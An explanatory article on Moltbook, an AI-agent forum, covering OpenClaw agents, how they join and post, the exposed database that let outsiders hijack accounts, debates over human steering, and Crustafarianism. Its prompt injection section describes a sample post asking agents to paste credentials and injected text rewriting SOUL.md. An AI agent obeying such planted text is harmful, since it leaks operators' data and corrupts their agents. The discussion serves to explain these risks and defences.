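# Agent-only social networks: Moltbook and mass interaction among individually run AI agents

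## Moltbook and the personal agents that posted on it

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026 and modeled it on Reddit. Accounts post text or links in topic-based communities called submolts, and other accounts comment and vote. Schlicht intended each account for an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or posting online, and carries them out with tools. People can read the site, but it gives them no button for posting.

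Most of these agents belonged to private individuals rather than companies or laboratories. Their owners already used them as assistants for tasks such as writing code, sorting email and, in one case, reminding an Indonesian family to pray five times a day. Within days the agents were posting about consciousness, founding a religion, writing manifestos against humans and promoting crypto tokens. Observers immediately disagreed over whether this behavior came from the agents themselves or from people acting through them. Much of that disagreement depends on what text the model receives before it writes a post and who wrote that text.

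### How OpenClaw builds an agent

Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a message and answers it, a personal agent has standing access to accounts and files, keeps notes between conversations, and can start work without a new request. Its operator is the person who sets it up, owns it and pays for it. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic objected to the resemblance to its Claude models, and to OpenClaw three days later. Moltbook took its name from Moltbot. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) explains that OpenClaw runs on the operator's own hardware, so it can open and change local files directly. It also connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

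An agent's language model is replaceable. Operators rent one from a provider or download one, and it does not learn from use. Configuration files, which are ordinary editable text, make each agent distinct. The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026, *Autoreflection*) describes the main ones in a study of Moltbook's first twelve days. SOUL.md holds the agent's character and loads at each activation. IDENTITY.md sets out how the agent appears to others. MEMORY.md is a compressed history, often compressed by the agent itself. Compression is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and longer files leave less room for tools and planning. The agent can edit these files as well as read them, so a sentence it writes into MEMORY.md on Monday is part of its input on Tuesday, alongside the sentences its operator wrote.

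The stock text in these files is far from neutral. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), a study of scientific discussion on Moltbook, quotes principles from SOUL.md such as "have opinions" and "private things stay private". Lewis found that by July 2026 the SOUL.md template opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and the IDENTITY.md template described the file as "the start of figuring out who you are". Operators can delete this text. If they keep it, the agent loads it before writing anything and is likely to write about its own nature on any forum.

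Tools let the agent run commands in a terminal, fetch web pages or send messages. Operators give it new abilities with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads. A skill for using a website may be just a page of English with some sample commands, and the model works out the remaining steps. OpenClaw users share thousands of skills on a public registry called ClawHub. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, one of the first detailed accounts of how Moltbook used skills, the British software developer Simon Willison (2026) warned in passing that a skill's scripts can steal the operator's cryptocurrency.

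The last component is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals so it can act without a new request. Moltbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a copy of the software's documentation from 6 January 2026, gives the default prompt. The agent should read HEARTBEAT.md if that file exists, consider outstanding tasks, and check up on "your human" now and then during the day. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, which the software treats as a bare acknowledgement. Steinberger's design suited an assistant that speaks up about a forgotten task and otherwise stays quiet, but Schlicht found another use for it.

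### Joining the site

In late January, Moltbook's home page gave operators a single line to send to their agents, an instruction to read the site's skill file, skill.md, and follow it. The operator didn't have to do anything else to install the skill. The agent fetched the file and ran its commands, which saved a copy to the agent's skills folder along with a companion file, heartbeat.md.

An early version of the skill file, 1.7.0, survives in a directory of agent skills as Playbooks' *moltbook skill* and describes how an agent then registers. The agent sends its name and a short description to Moltbook's API (application programming interface, which lets programs use the site). Moltbook sends back an API key, which serves as the agent's password from then on, along with a claim link and a verification code such as "reef-X4B2". The agent passes the link to its operator, who posts a verification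 tweet from an X account, and Moltbook activates the agent. According to the file, this step is meant to prevent spam by allowing only one agent per X account, and to make a person answerable for what the agent does. A later version, which a third party uploaded to the registry as ClawHub's *moltbook*, adds an email check before the tweet. The email address gives the operator a login to a dashboard for watching the agent's activity and replacing a lost key.

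A claim tweet shows that somebody with an X account vouches for the agent, but not who writes the posts, since anyone who holds the key can send the same requests by hand. Moltbook had no test for this at launch and added one in February. Under the system in the ClawHub copy, a new post, comment or submolt stays hidden until its author solves an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written with scrambled capitals and stray punctuation. For example, if a lobster swims at twenty metres and slows by five, the answer is 15.00. The time limit is five minutes, or 30 seconds for a new submolt, and ten failures in a row suspend the account. A person can still pass the test, either by patiently solving the problem within five minutes or by using a script to send it to a language model.

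### A visit, from waking to posting

Registering does not by itself make an agent post. The skill file includes a warning about this ("Without a reminder, you might register and then... forget") and a few lines for the agent to copy into its own HEARTBEAT.md. According to these lines, if enough time has passed since the last check, the agent should fetch Moltbook's heartbeat.md from the web, follow it, and note the time.

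Sources differ on how long an agent should wait before checking Moltbook again. The Playbooks copy has "every 4+ hours", and Willison quoted the same words on 30 January. Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary of the routine, also has four hours or more, "or whenever". The ClawHub copy has 30 minutes, and Schlicht gave roughly that figure to the press in launch week. A revision of the file accounts for part of the gap. Part may also come from confusing OpenClaw's timer, which wakes the agent, with Moltbook's line, which is only a condition the agent checks once it is awake. Operators can ignore both. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports an experiment on the live site in which the researchers woke each of their own agents every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions apiece over a week. An agent on the half-hour schedule makes up to 48 visits a day,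 compared with at most six on the four-hour schedule.

Once awake, the agent works through a checklist. According to Glama's summary, it checks for a new version of the skill once a day, confirms that its account has an owner, checks private messages, reads the feed, considers posting if its last post was at least a day ago, and then browses, votes, comments and follows. It contacts the operator only in certain cases, such as a request for private messages or a controversial mention.

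The agent receives the feed as a list of posts sorted by "hot", "new", "top" or "rising", and the file's sample request asks for 25 at a time. An agent can also request a personal feed of posts from the submolts and accounts it follows. The model reads the list and outputs the next action, which may be a vote, a comment, a reply to another comment, a new post with a title and a submolt, or nothing. Each upvote adds one point to the author's karma score, and each downvote subtracts one. Any agent can also create a submolt and, as its owner, pin posts and appoint moderators.

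A log on ChatBotKit records one such visit by an agent that ran on different software. The agent fetched Moltbook's instructions, found the hot feed full of introspective posts by an account named Hazel_OC, and chose a similar subject, personality drift and SOUL.md, because it was "clearly resonating". This is only one agent's log, but the feedback loop it records is probably common. An agent with no task of its own takes its subject from the feed, and the feed favours whatever earlier agents upvoted, so a theme that gets ahead early can stay ahead without anybody planning it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a security paper, adds that Moltbook's visibility mechanisms determine both which posts agents see and which signs of authority and endorsement accompany them.

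### What the skill file suggested

Nearly every agent that joined in the intended way had read the skill file, so it is the obvious place to look for Schlicht's influence on what they wrote. Version 1.7.0 ends with a list of "Ideas to try", which suggests that agents create a submolt for their field, share interesting discoveries, welcome newcomers or "Start discussions about AI topics". The sample command for founding a submolt creates one named "aithoughts", described as "A place for agents to share musings". Another list gives requests an operator might make at any time, including "Post about what we did today". The later version drops the line about AI topics and adds "Share something you helped your human with today" and "Ask for advice on a tricky problem".

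Many posts fit these suggestions closely. When the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the site in its first days for Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the most upvoted post was a workmanlike account of a coding task. He also sent his own agent to take part, and it reported that it had linked a comment on the gap between sessions to the XML files it was debugging for him. Willison picked out a post from the submolt m/todayilearned in which an agent reported that "my human" had given it remote control of an Android phone, with a link to a setup guide. "Your human" appears throughout the skill file and in OpenClaw's default heartbeat prompt, so the phrase was in the agents' instructions from the start and was not slang they coined among themselves.

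Posts about operators' work were popular in January, but version 1.7.0 does not include the suggestion about having "helped your human", which limits how much that line can explain. Either the older wording or the contents of MEMORY.md may have been enough to prompt these posts. For a working assistant, that file is largely a record of jobs done for its operator.

Lewis argues that Moltbook's instructions "did not specifically encourage reflection" and looks to OpenClaw's looping files to explain the agents' introspection. She quotes version 1.12.0 of the instructions, which she first read in April, so her evidence is later than the posts she studies. The early version mostly supports her claim. Still, its invitation to discuss "AI topics" is close to inviting an AI to introspect, and the later version offers "What do agents think about consciousness?" as a sample search. Ethan Mollick of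 the Wharton School, whom Huamani interviewed, emphasized training instead. He said that models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post something will produce a Reddit comment with AI tropes.

Less conspicuous lines in the file probably shaped conduct just as much. Version 1.7.0 says that following another account "should be RARE" and lists conditions for it, while the later version says "don't be shy about following accounts you like!" The early limits allowed ten posts and 50 comments an hour, and the later ones allowed a post every half hour and 50 comments a day. The later file also ranks activities, with replies to comments on one's own posts near the top and new posts reserved for "when inspired". Counts of follows or replies on Moltbook therefore partly measure compliance with these lines, and they depend on which version the agents had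 loaded. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* used a stricter routine, in which every agent had to complete the same seven steps in order at each session, beginning with replies to comments on its own posts, so reply counts from that study reveal little about what a model would do without such instructions.

Operators could override any of this. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supposes that some operators let their agents post about whatever they liked, others set a topic, and others supplied text to post word for word. He thinks comments arrived too fast for people to have written all of them, but that any particularly interesting post might have originated with a person.

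### Prompt injection

An agent that can learn to use a website by reading a page of English can also be attacked through what it reads. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the operator's request, the configuration files and the fetched web page all reach the model as one body of text. Developers train models to give some parts of that text more authority than others and to refuse suspicious orders. Models have improved at this, but Willison judged in January 2026 that they were still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". For example, a post might offer a memory tip and add that readers should first paste the contents of their credentials file into a reply. A person would recognize this as an odd request from a stranger, but on every visit a model has to work out that the instruction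 came from someone other than its operator and that it should not comply.

The resulting harm depends on what the agent can access. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a means of sending data out. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook typically has all three, because it can access its operator's files, email and passwords, reads a feed written by strangers, and can post. Some operators bought a separate Mac Mini so that OpenClaw could not wreck their main computer. But as Willison pointed out, they still connected it to their private email, which left that data as exposed as before.

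An injected instruction can do lasting damage by changing an agent's configuration files. Lewis notes that it may lead an agent with write access to edit its own SOUL.md, and the altered text then loads at every later activation, long after the original post has left the feed. The heartbeat makes this harder to notice. According to OpenClaw's documentation, heartbeat turns run in the agent's "main session", which its operator also uses, so strangers' posts and the operator's requests can end up in the same context. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* treats this as a design flaw, because what an agent picks up in the background can contaminate its memory without the operator seeing it.

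Moltbook's set-up carried a further risk that did not require a hostile post. Agents that followed the standard routine fetched instructions from Moltbook's server at each check and carried them out, so whoever controlled that one file could direct all of them at once. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse the arrangement or suffer a break-in. The later skill file warns agents in capitals never to send the API key to any other domain, and to refuse any request for it from a tool, agent or prompt. The advice is sound, but it is only more text, which the model must weigh against the attacker's text. Willison considered CaMeL, a proposal from Google DeepMind, the most promising direction, but had yet to see a convincing implementation. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still left its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) off by default.

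### From launch to Meta's ownership

Schlicht says he wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent built a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". He says he wrote none of the code himself and directed an AI assistant to produce it. The oldest item in the dataset Lewis used is a welcome post from Schlicht's agent, ClawdClawderberg, dated 27 January. Other agents began to arrive the next day.

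Moltbook grew quickly. Its home page showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments when Willison captured it for his 30 January article. Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity", and a crypto token named MOLT rose sharply as the site grew. Huamani reported that the site's counter had passed 1.6 million registered agents by 5 February, although the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them.

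On 31 January, the technology news site 404 Media revealed in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* that an open database allowed outsiders to take over the agents' accounts. Moltbook went offline on 1 February and returned on 3 February with every API key reset, so all agents had to authenticate again before posting. The lobster puzzles followed later in February. On 3 March, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, the site listed 2,852,409 agents, 1,772,183 posts, 12,125,773 comments and 18,738 submolts.

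Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, for an undisclosed price. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI division. Meta's stated interest was in connecting agents, and had little to do with the posts that had made the site famous. In a statement carried by Engadget's *Meta is buying Moltbook, the ridiculous social network populated by AI bots*, a spokesperson praised the founders' way of "connecting agents through an always-on directory" and spoke of agents that would work for people and businesses. Such a directory would let one person's agent find another's. OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February, with a foundation to take over OpenClaw. Less than six weeks after Moltbook's launch, the creators of the forum and of its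 main software had therefore joined or were about to join large AI companies.

Meta has kept the forum open as of late 2026. Registration all but stopped after the sale. By 6 June the site had 2,895,874 registered agents, only 1.5 per cent more than in early March, and it listed 206,839 of them as human-verified. Agents kept posting, however. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, so well over half of the posts date from after 3 March. When Lewis checked the live site in July, the archived posts she looked up from its first days were still there unchanged, and the skill file still included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

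## How many agents there were and who was steering them

Moltbook's counter showed 2.9 million registered agents in June 2026. But registering takes only one request to Moltbook's server, and at launch nothing stopped a person from sending a million of them. Only about 7 per cent of the registered agents had a verified owner, and a similar share had ever posted or commented. The counts also don't measure how much of what the active agents posted came from a person.

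### Registered, verified and active agents

*Hacking Moltbook*, security firm Wiz's account of a database it found open at the end of January, compares the number of registered agents with the number of owners. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) counted the agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks and looked up their owners' X accounts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted active agents over eight months. The other figures in the table come from Moltbook's own counter.

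| Count | What it covers | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Registered agents | about 1 February |
| about 17,000 | Owners in the exposed database | 31 January |
| 55,932 | Agents that had posted or commented | to 10 February |
| 18,651 | Owners' X accounts | to 10 February |
| 2,895,874 | Registered agents | 6 June |
| 206,839 | Agents labelled human-verified | 6 June |
| 184,909 | Agents that had posted or commented | to 6 October |

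The number of registered agents rose from 32,912 on 30 January to 1.5 million in about two days. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* put the number of posts at that stage at just over 124,000, or one for every 12 agents. Much of the growth may have come from a test by Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz. He wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, and Huamani later gave the figure as 1 million. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that Nagli could register a million in minutes.

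This undermines Wiz's much-quoted ratio of 88 agents per human owner, which is 1.5 million divided by 17,000. If a million of the accounts were Nagli's, the ratio for everybody else falls to about 29, assuming every account had an owner. But registration comes before the claim tweet, so the counter includes accounts that nobody claimed. In June, 93 per cent of registered agents lacked the human-verified label. Li's figures suggest about three agents per owner, if the 18,651 owner accounts cover all the agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks.

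There may be fewer people than owner accounts. Li found that 5,765 of the owner accounts had no followers, which suggests somebody created them just for Moltbook. Another 1,247 had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated sign-ups. The AI Safety Newsletter describes Moltbook's agents as verified through a link to a human owner, but one person can control many X accounts.

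De Marzo, Marin and Garcia put active agents at about 12 per cent of registered accounts, but they divide by the 1.5 million accounts registered by early February. Using the June total, the share is 6 per cent. Their figure is also cumulative. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that, and by October only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. Li's count is smaller because the study covers a shorter period and collected comments less completely. It has every post but full comment threads for only 11.6 per cent of comments, so it misses many agents that commented but never posted.

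### The open database

The open database that 404 Media reported on 31 January held the agents' API keys, which are Moltbook's only way of identifying an agent. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the fault, and Nagli found it independently.

Schlicht's AI assistant had built the site on Supabase, a hosted database service. Such a site sends a Supabase key to every visitor's browser. The key can be public because it only identifies the project, while separate rules, called row-level security, control which records a visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. Nagli found the key in the site's JavaScript within minutes, asked the database for the names and API keys of some agents, and received them as though he were an administrator.

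The database held keys for all 1.5 million agents, along with about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys in plain text. An outsider with an agent's key could post, comment and send messages as that agent, and other agents would see nothing unusual.

Outsiders could change an existing post without the agent's key. Nagli replaced the text of a live post with a note about his test, and he could still edit posts after Moltbook had blocked outsiders from reading the sensitive tables. According to Wiz's timeline, he first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability at 01:00 the next morning.

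Many of Moltbook's most famous posts date from before that fix. An outsider could in principle have written any of them, or altered them after they were posted. Wiz showed that this was possible but reported no tampering apart from its own edit. Resetting every key on 3 February made the exposed keys useless, but it didn't stop people from posting through their own accounts.

### People posing as agents, and the test for AI

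Agents post by running short commands in a terminal, and Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* points out that nothing stops a person from typing the same ones. In early February, Wired reporter Reece Rogers copied the commands from the agents' instructions and posted on the site himself. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* notes that he was testing what many people already suspected.

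The lobster puzzles that Moltbook introduced later that month are a reverse CAPTCHA, which visitors solve to prove that they are not human. Since a person can write the post and have a language model solve the puzzle, a correct answer shows only that a model was available when the post went up.

Genuine agents can also fail the test. Lewis reports that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0, a prolific agent that wrote mostly about security, for failing a challenge. eudaemon_0 had recommended that agents protect themselves by sending a disposable helper to read the feed. The helper would have no access to passwords or keys and could only return a summary. Lewis points out that such a helper could not answer a challenge that arrived through the site's content. A careful operator's agent might therefore fail a test that a person with a short script would pass.

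The difficulty is partly that nobody has settled what the test should detect. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Nolan that there was "definitely no definition for an authentic AI". For example, a program that posts the same advertisement every hour is neither a person nor the kind of agent Schlicht had in mind.

### Li's timing method

Li tried to identify which agents ran by themselves from the timing of their posts. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent at fixed intervals, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even gaps. People prompt their agents at irregular times, which should make the gaps uneven.

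Li measured how unevenly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean makes an agent that posts hourly comparable to one that posts daily. Perfectly even gaps give 0. Li left out comments because an agent may comment at odd times in response to others. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous, values above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything in between as mixed.

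Suppose an agent posts six times, at gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.16, well inside the autonomous range. If the gaps are instead 4, 4, 4, 24 and 4 hours, the mean and standard deviation are both 8 hours. The coefficient is then 1.0, at the edge of the human-influenced range, even though the operator may only have closed a laptop for a day.

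Li classified only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, leaving out the other 82 per cent of the 55,932 agents in the data. Of those classified, 15.3 per cent (1,510) were labelled autonomous, 54.8 per cent (5,387) human-influenced and 29.9 per cent mixed. The human-influenced group was therefore less than a tenth of all agents in the data.

From this and related evidence, Li concluded that the stories that made Moltbook famous were "overwhelmingly human-driven". One argument is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify the first poster for only four of them. If 15 per cent of agents are autonomous, four picked at random will include no autonomous agent about half the time, so the result would be unsurprising even if timing were unrelated to who started a theme.

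### Lewis's objection

Lewis accepts half of the method. No person is likely to post on the exact minute of every half-hour, day and night, for a week, so that kind of regularity shows automation, but irregular posting doesn't show that a human is behind it. An agent may wake early because another account mentioned it, try again later because the server rejected a request, or stop because the laptop shut down or the operator's credit with a model provider ran out. It may also wake on time and decide not to post.

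These ordinary causes can move an agent's coefficient far outside the autonomous range without any human intervention. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random one in five of its visits will have a long-run coefficient of about 0.89. One that publishes three posts within a few seconds at each four-hourly visit will have a coefficient of about 1.4.

Nights have a similar effect, because an agent on a laptop stops when the laptop sleeps. If it posts every hour from eight in the morning until midnight and then stays silent for eight hours, its coefficient is about 1.17, and Li's method labels it human-influenced. For the same reason, activity on the site can rise and fall with the operators' time zones without anybody typing. A daily cycle shows when computers are on, and perhaps when people are awake, but not whether people are writing the posts.

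Low scores can also mislead, at least when an account has few posts. If a person posts five times at random moments, the four gaps between posts will be even enough to score below 0.5 about one time in five. Chance cannot plausibly produce the regularity Lewis describes, a week or more of posting on the minute, but Li's autonomous group includes agents with as few as five posts.

Even genuine regularity in posting shows only that software set the schedule. An agent following the four-hour routine in Moltbook's instructions would visit six times a day. The median agent in Li's autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, nearly twice that number, so many of these accounts must have followed some other timer. Some may have been OpenClaw agents on a faster heartbeat. Others may have been plain scripts with no language model choosing what to do. When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site had no way to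 tell such scripts from agents.

Lewis relies on posting speed in her own case studies. In eleven days eudaemon_0 published 310 posts and 6,224 comments. Nearly half of its comments came less than five seconds after the one before, and once two comments of more than 700 characters each arrived within a thousandth of a second of each other, which is faster than anyone could type. Speed is better evidence than regularity because ordinary interruptions cannot produce it, and it identifies agents that post in bursts, which Li's measure would tend to label human-influenced. But it rules out only a person typing the comments live. An operator could still have told the agent what to argue, or a script could have submitted text that somebody prepared earlier.

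### Checking the method against the shutdown

Li looked for other signs of human involvement that might confirm the timing labels, both in the posts (promotional language, reports of a completed task and forced talk about being an AI) and in the owners' X accounts. Neither set of signs matched the timing labels. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.04 in both cases, and neither result was statistically significant.

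The study introduced content and ownership as signals that should correlate with human influence, but they did not support the timing-based labels. Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human influence. That may be right, and a search for key phrases is crude and could miss a real connection. Li accepts that the case for the timing method therefore depends mainly on what happened when Moltbook shut down.

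When Moltbook reopened on 3 February, agents needed new API keys before they could post. If people were closely involved in running the irregular accounts, they should have noticed the reopening sooner and brought their agents back first. The paper reports that this happened. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

The results section reports the opposite, with the autonomous share rising from 9.2 per cent between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. Li argues that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did. The two sections' percentages can both be correct, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but their explanations conflict, because in the introduction the regular agents are waiting for their operators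 to authenticate them again. The overall figure of 36.9 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8 per cent that the paper gives elsewhere for irregular accounts.

The outage could produce both percentages. It left a long gap in the record of every agent that posted before and after it, and Li's description of the method mentions removing gaps of under a second but not long ones. The paper gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, although the start time in its methods section would make it nearly 68. An agent that posted exactly every four hours from launch to 10 February, except while the site was down, would have a coefficient of 1.02 with a 44-hour gap and 1.56 with a 68-hour gap. Li's method would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced in either case.

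Accounts that came back within hours had probably been active before the shutdown, so most of them would have a gap in their activity and look irregular regardless of how they worked. The 47.9 per cent figure comes from a window that begins with the reopening, which excludes the gap, so regular agents look regular again. Neither result is therefore much evidence about human steering.

This does not explain the 9.2 per cent before the shutdown, when the gap was not yet in the record. Operators may have been prompting their agents constantly when Moltbook was most in the news, as Li believes. Agents may also have posted in bursts, which the early limit of ten posts an hour allowed. Li had no posts of known origin and could not test which explanation was right. Li also says that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Its figure of 54.8 per cent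 measures uneven posting among frequent posters, not the share of Moltbook that people controlled.

### Writing, prompting and configuring

Arguments about whether Moltbook was "really" AI often conflate three kinds of human involvement. A person can write a post and publish it from the agent's account; prompt the agent to post, with or without giving it a topic; or write the agent's character into its configuration files and leave it to run. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a similar distinction when he told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on a topic that a human had chosen.

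A post written by a person is not evidence about AI behavior. Rogers showed that people could easily write posts themselves, but nobody has measured how often they did. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia argue that there was too much activity for people to have plausibly controlled each interaction. Li counted 3.86 million comments in the first two weeks, but that is only about 15 a day for each owner account, which a determined person could type. The busiest accounts are stronger evidence for the argument, since eudaemon_0 averaged more than 560 comments a day.

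Prompts vary widely in how much they determine what an agent posts. An operator might dictate the subject, argument and tone, so that the model only supplies the wording. Lewis quotes an agent at the other extreme, S1nth, which said its operator set it up one afternoon and told it to go and post while he scrolled through his phone. If that account is accurate, a person caused the post but had almost no part in its content.

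A prompt can also be a standing instruction, in which case the timing of posts can be misleading about who is steering the agent. If an operator adds a line to HEARTBEAT.md telling the agent to praise a certain product at every visit, the agent posts on schedule and Li's method classifies it as autonomous, although its owner decided what every post would say. Conversely, an agent looks human-influenced if its operator types "have a look at Moltbook" at odd moments and lets it do as it likes, although it chose every subject itself. Li acknowledges the first problem, noting that an operator may have an agent post promotional content at regular intervals.

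Configuration is the least visible kind of steering. AI-Noon, the assistant that reminded an Indonesian family to pray, also had Sufi traditions built into its set-up, according to Lewis, and it wrote about Islamic scholarship on Moltbook. Its operator had made such posts likely without needing to ask for them, much as OpenClaw's default SOUL.md made posts about becoming someone likely for agents whose operators never edited the file. It seems wrong to call these posts human-written, but an agent with different files would have written something else.

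*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steering an agent from controlling it. An agent may take a general goal from its user and still count as autonomous if it remains "the primary locus of decision-making". By this definition, S1nth's post probably qualifies, but a dictated one does not. AI-Noon also qualifies, because an agent given a character still decides what to say and when. To apply the definition, researchers need the operator's prompts, the configuration files and a log of the session, which for most Moltbook agents exist only on private computers. The paper concludes that it is difficult to determine from public traces alone how far agents' own decisions drove what they did.

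eudaemon_0 is a good example of the difficulty. Its speed rules out a person typing its comments. Its favourite subject was trust between agents, and Lewis notes that its regular work was building a security tool for agents on its operator's behalf. It also promoted a particular messaging app for agents, which alarmed some human readers until Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that the app's creator was eudaemon_0's own operator. Alexander saw "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human puppeteering. The agent may have recommended the app because its memory files were full of work on it, or because its operator told it to advertise, and the posts would look the same in either case.

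## Crustafarianism and the agents' writing about memory and identity

Crustafarianism, the religion that helped make Moltbook famous, appeared on the site's second day. Its doctrine is about how, when a session ends, an agent loses any memory it has not saved to a file. Agents with no interest in religion also wrote about this problem, often more practically. The religion is harder to attribute than the rest of this writing because it had a website, a membership system and an operator who publicized it on X.

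### The Church of Molt

Li dates the founding post to 20:40 UTC on 29 January. It opened with the words "The Church of Molt is open" and listed 63 prophet seats as remaining. One of the 64 seats was therefore already taken. According to *Church of Molt*, an early copy of the joining instructions, later arrivals would become ordinary members of the congregation, and only prophets could add to the scripture. But once the seats had filled, the church invited every member to submit verses.

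The church has five tenets: memory is sacred, question your purpose, serve without subservience, build meaningful artifacts, and the Molt is coming. The first comes with the advice to "preserve what matters", which for an OpenClaw agent means saving it to a file. The last treats losing whatever isn't saved as "growth through shedding", since a lobster has to shed its shell to grow. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026), a study of Moltbook's first nine days, found that believers had a lobster god called Lorb and described consciousness as molting and backups of SOUL.md as a kind of afterlife.

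The second and third tenets, which concern operators, are mild. They call for "partnership, not ownership" and contain no suggestion that an agent should stop working. Much of the rest is parody. One scripture begins "In the beginning was the Prompt", modeled on the Gospel of John, and new members perform a Claw Dance for their operators that ends with a pinch.

On 30 January, the X user rk said the agent that founded Crustafarianism was theirs. In a post that the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced, rk wrote "my ai agent built a religion while i slept" and "i woke up to 43 prophets". rk said they had only given the agent access to Moltbook, and that it had designed the faith, built the website and written the theology. Scott Alexander had first suspected that Moltbook's owner was using an AI to generate amusing communities. He added rk's claim to his Astral Codex Ten survey, noting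 that if it was true, individual agents really were founding communities.

Little else supports the claim. Li does not name the account behind the founding post, so only rk's word connects it to rk's agent. The post went up in the afternoon across the mainland United States and before dawn in East Asia, so whether rk was asleep depends on where rk lives. A count of seats was already running, which suggests that the membership system came first and the post advertised it. Either an agent with a terminal or a person with a coding assistant could have built all this in a few hours. rk's post does not include the agent's instructions, which would show whether starting a religion was the agent's own idea.

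### What joining did to an agent

An agent could join by running a script, and at least one version of that script changed the agent's configuration files. The ClawHub user molteper published that version as *Church of Molt*, version 1.1.6. According to ClawHub's automated security review, the script registers the agent with the church's website, submits a first verse, saves a key for later submissions, writes a memory file named molt-initiation.md, and creates SOUL.md or adds to it. The review rated the skill benign, with a note that operators should expect these changes.

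Whatever the script added to SOUL.md would be part of the agent's input in every later session, even when it was only sorting email. In this sense an agent could literally convert, but membership figures don't show how many did. The early copy of the instructions mentions only a stored login token, and it also gives a single web request that registers a name and a blessing without running the script. The first prophets may therefore have joined without changing their SOUL.md files.

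A later version, ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, never writes to SOUL.md. It creates a separate file, faith.md, containing the tenets and the agent's verse, but only if whoever runs the script asks for it. It also tells agents to join only when their operator has explicitly requested it, and not to pass the install command to other agents without permission. These sensible precautions also make later members poor evidence of what agents choose to believe, because an agent that follows the rules joins only when its operator wants it to.

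### How large it was

The religion was small. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 of 3,790 submolts were about religion. The main Crustafarian one had 153 posts, about one in 900 on the site, and 51 subscribers, 0.2 per cent of the 27,269 agents in their data. The church claimed more than 500 members in version 1.1.6 and more than 850 by about early March, but it counted registrations on its own website, which did not require a Moltbook account.

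Li measured how common the religion was by searching posts and comments for keywords. The share containing at least one fell from 0.51 per cent before the shutdown to 0.18 per cent after it. Both figures are probably too high, because the keywords include "prophet", which would also match posts about Islam, and "the claw", which would also match mentions of the Claw Republic, a self-declared government of agents that Alexander came across.

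Li takes the fall as a sign that people had been keeping the theme going, but all six themes in the study became less common after the shutdown. The phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, fell further, by a factor of 3.93. The theme would also have declined if the joke had gone stale or if many new accounts had arrived and posted about something else.

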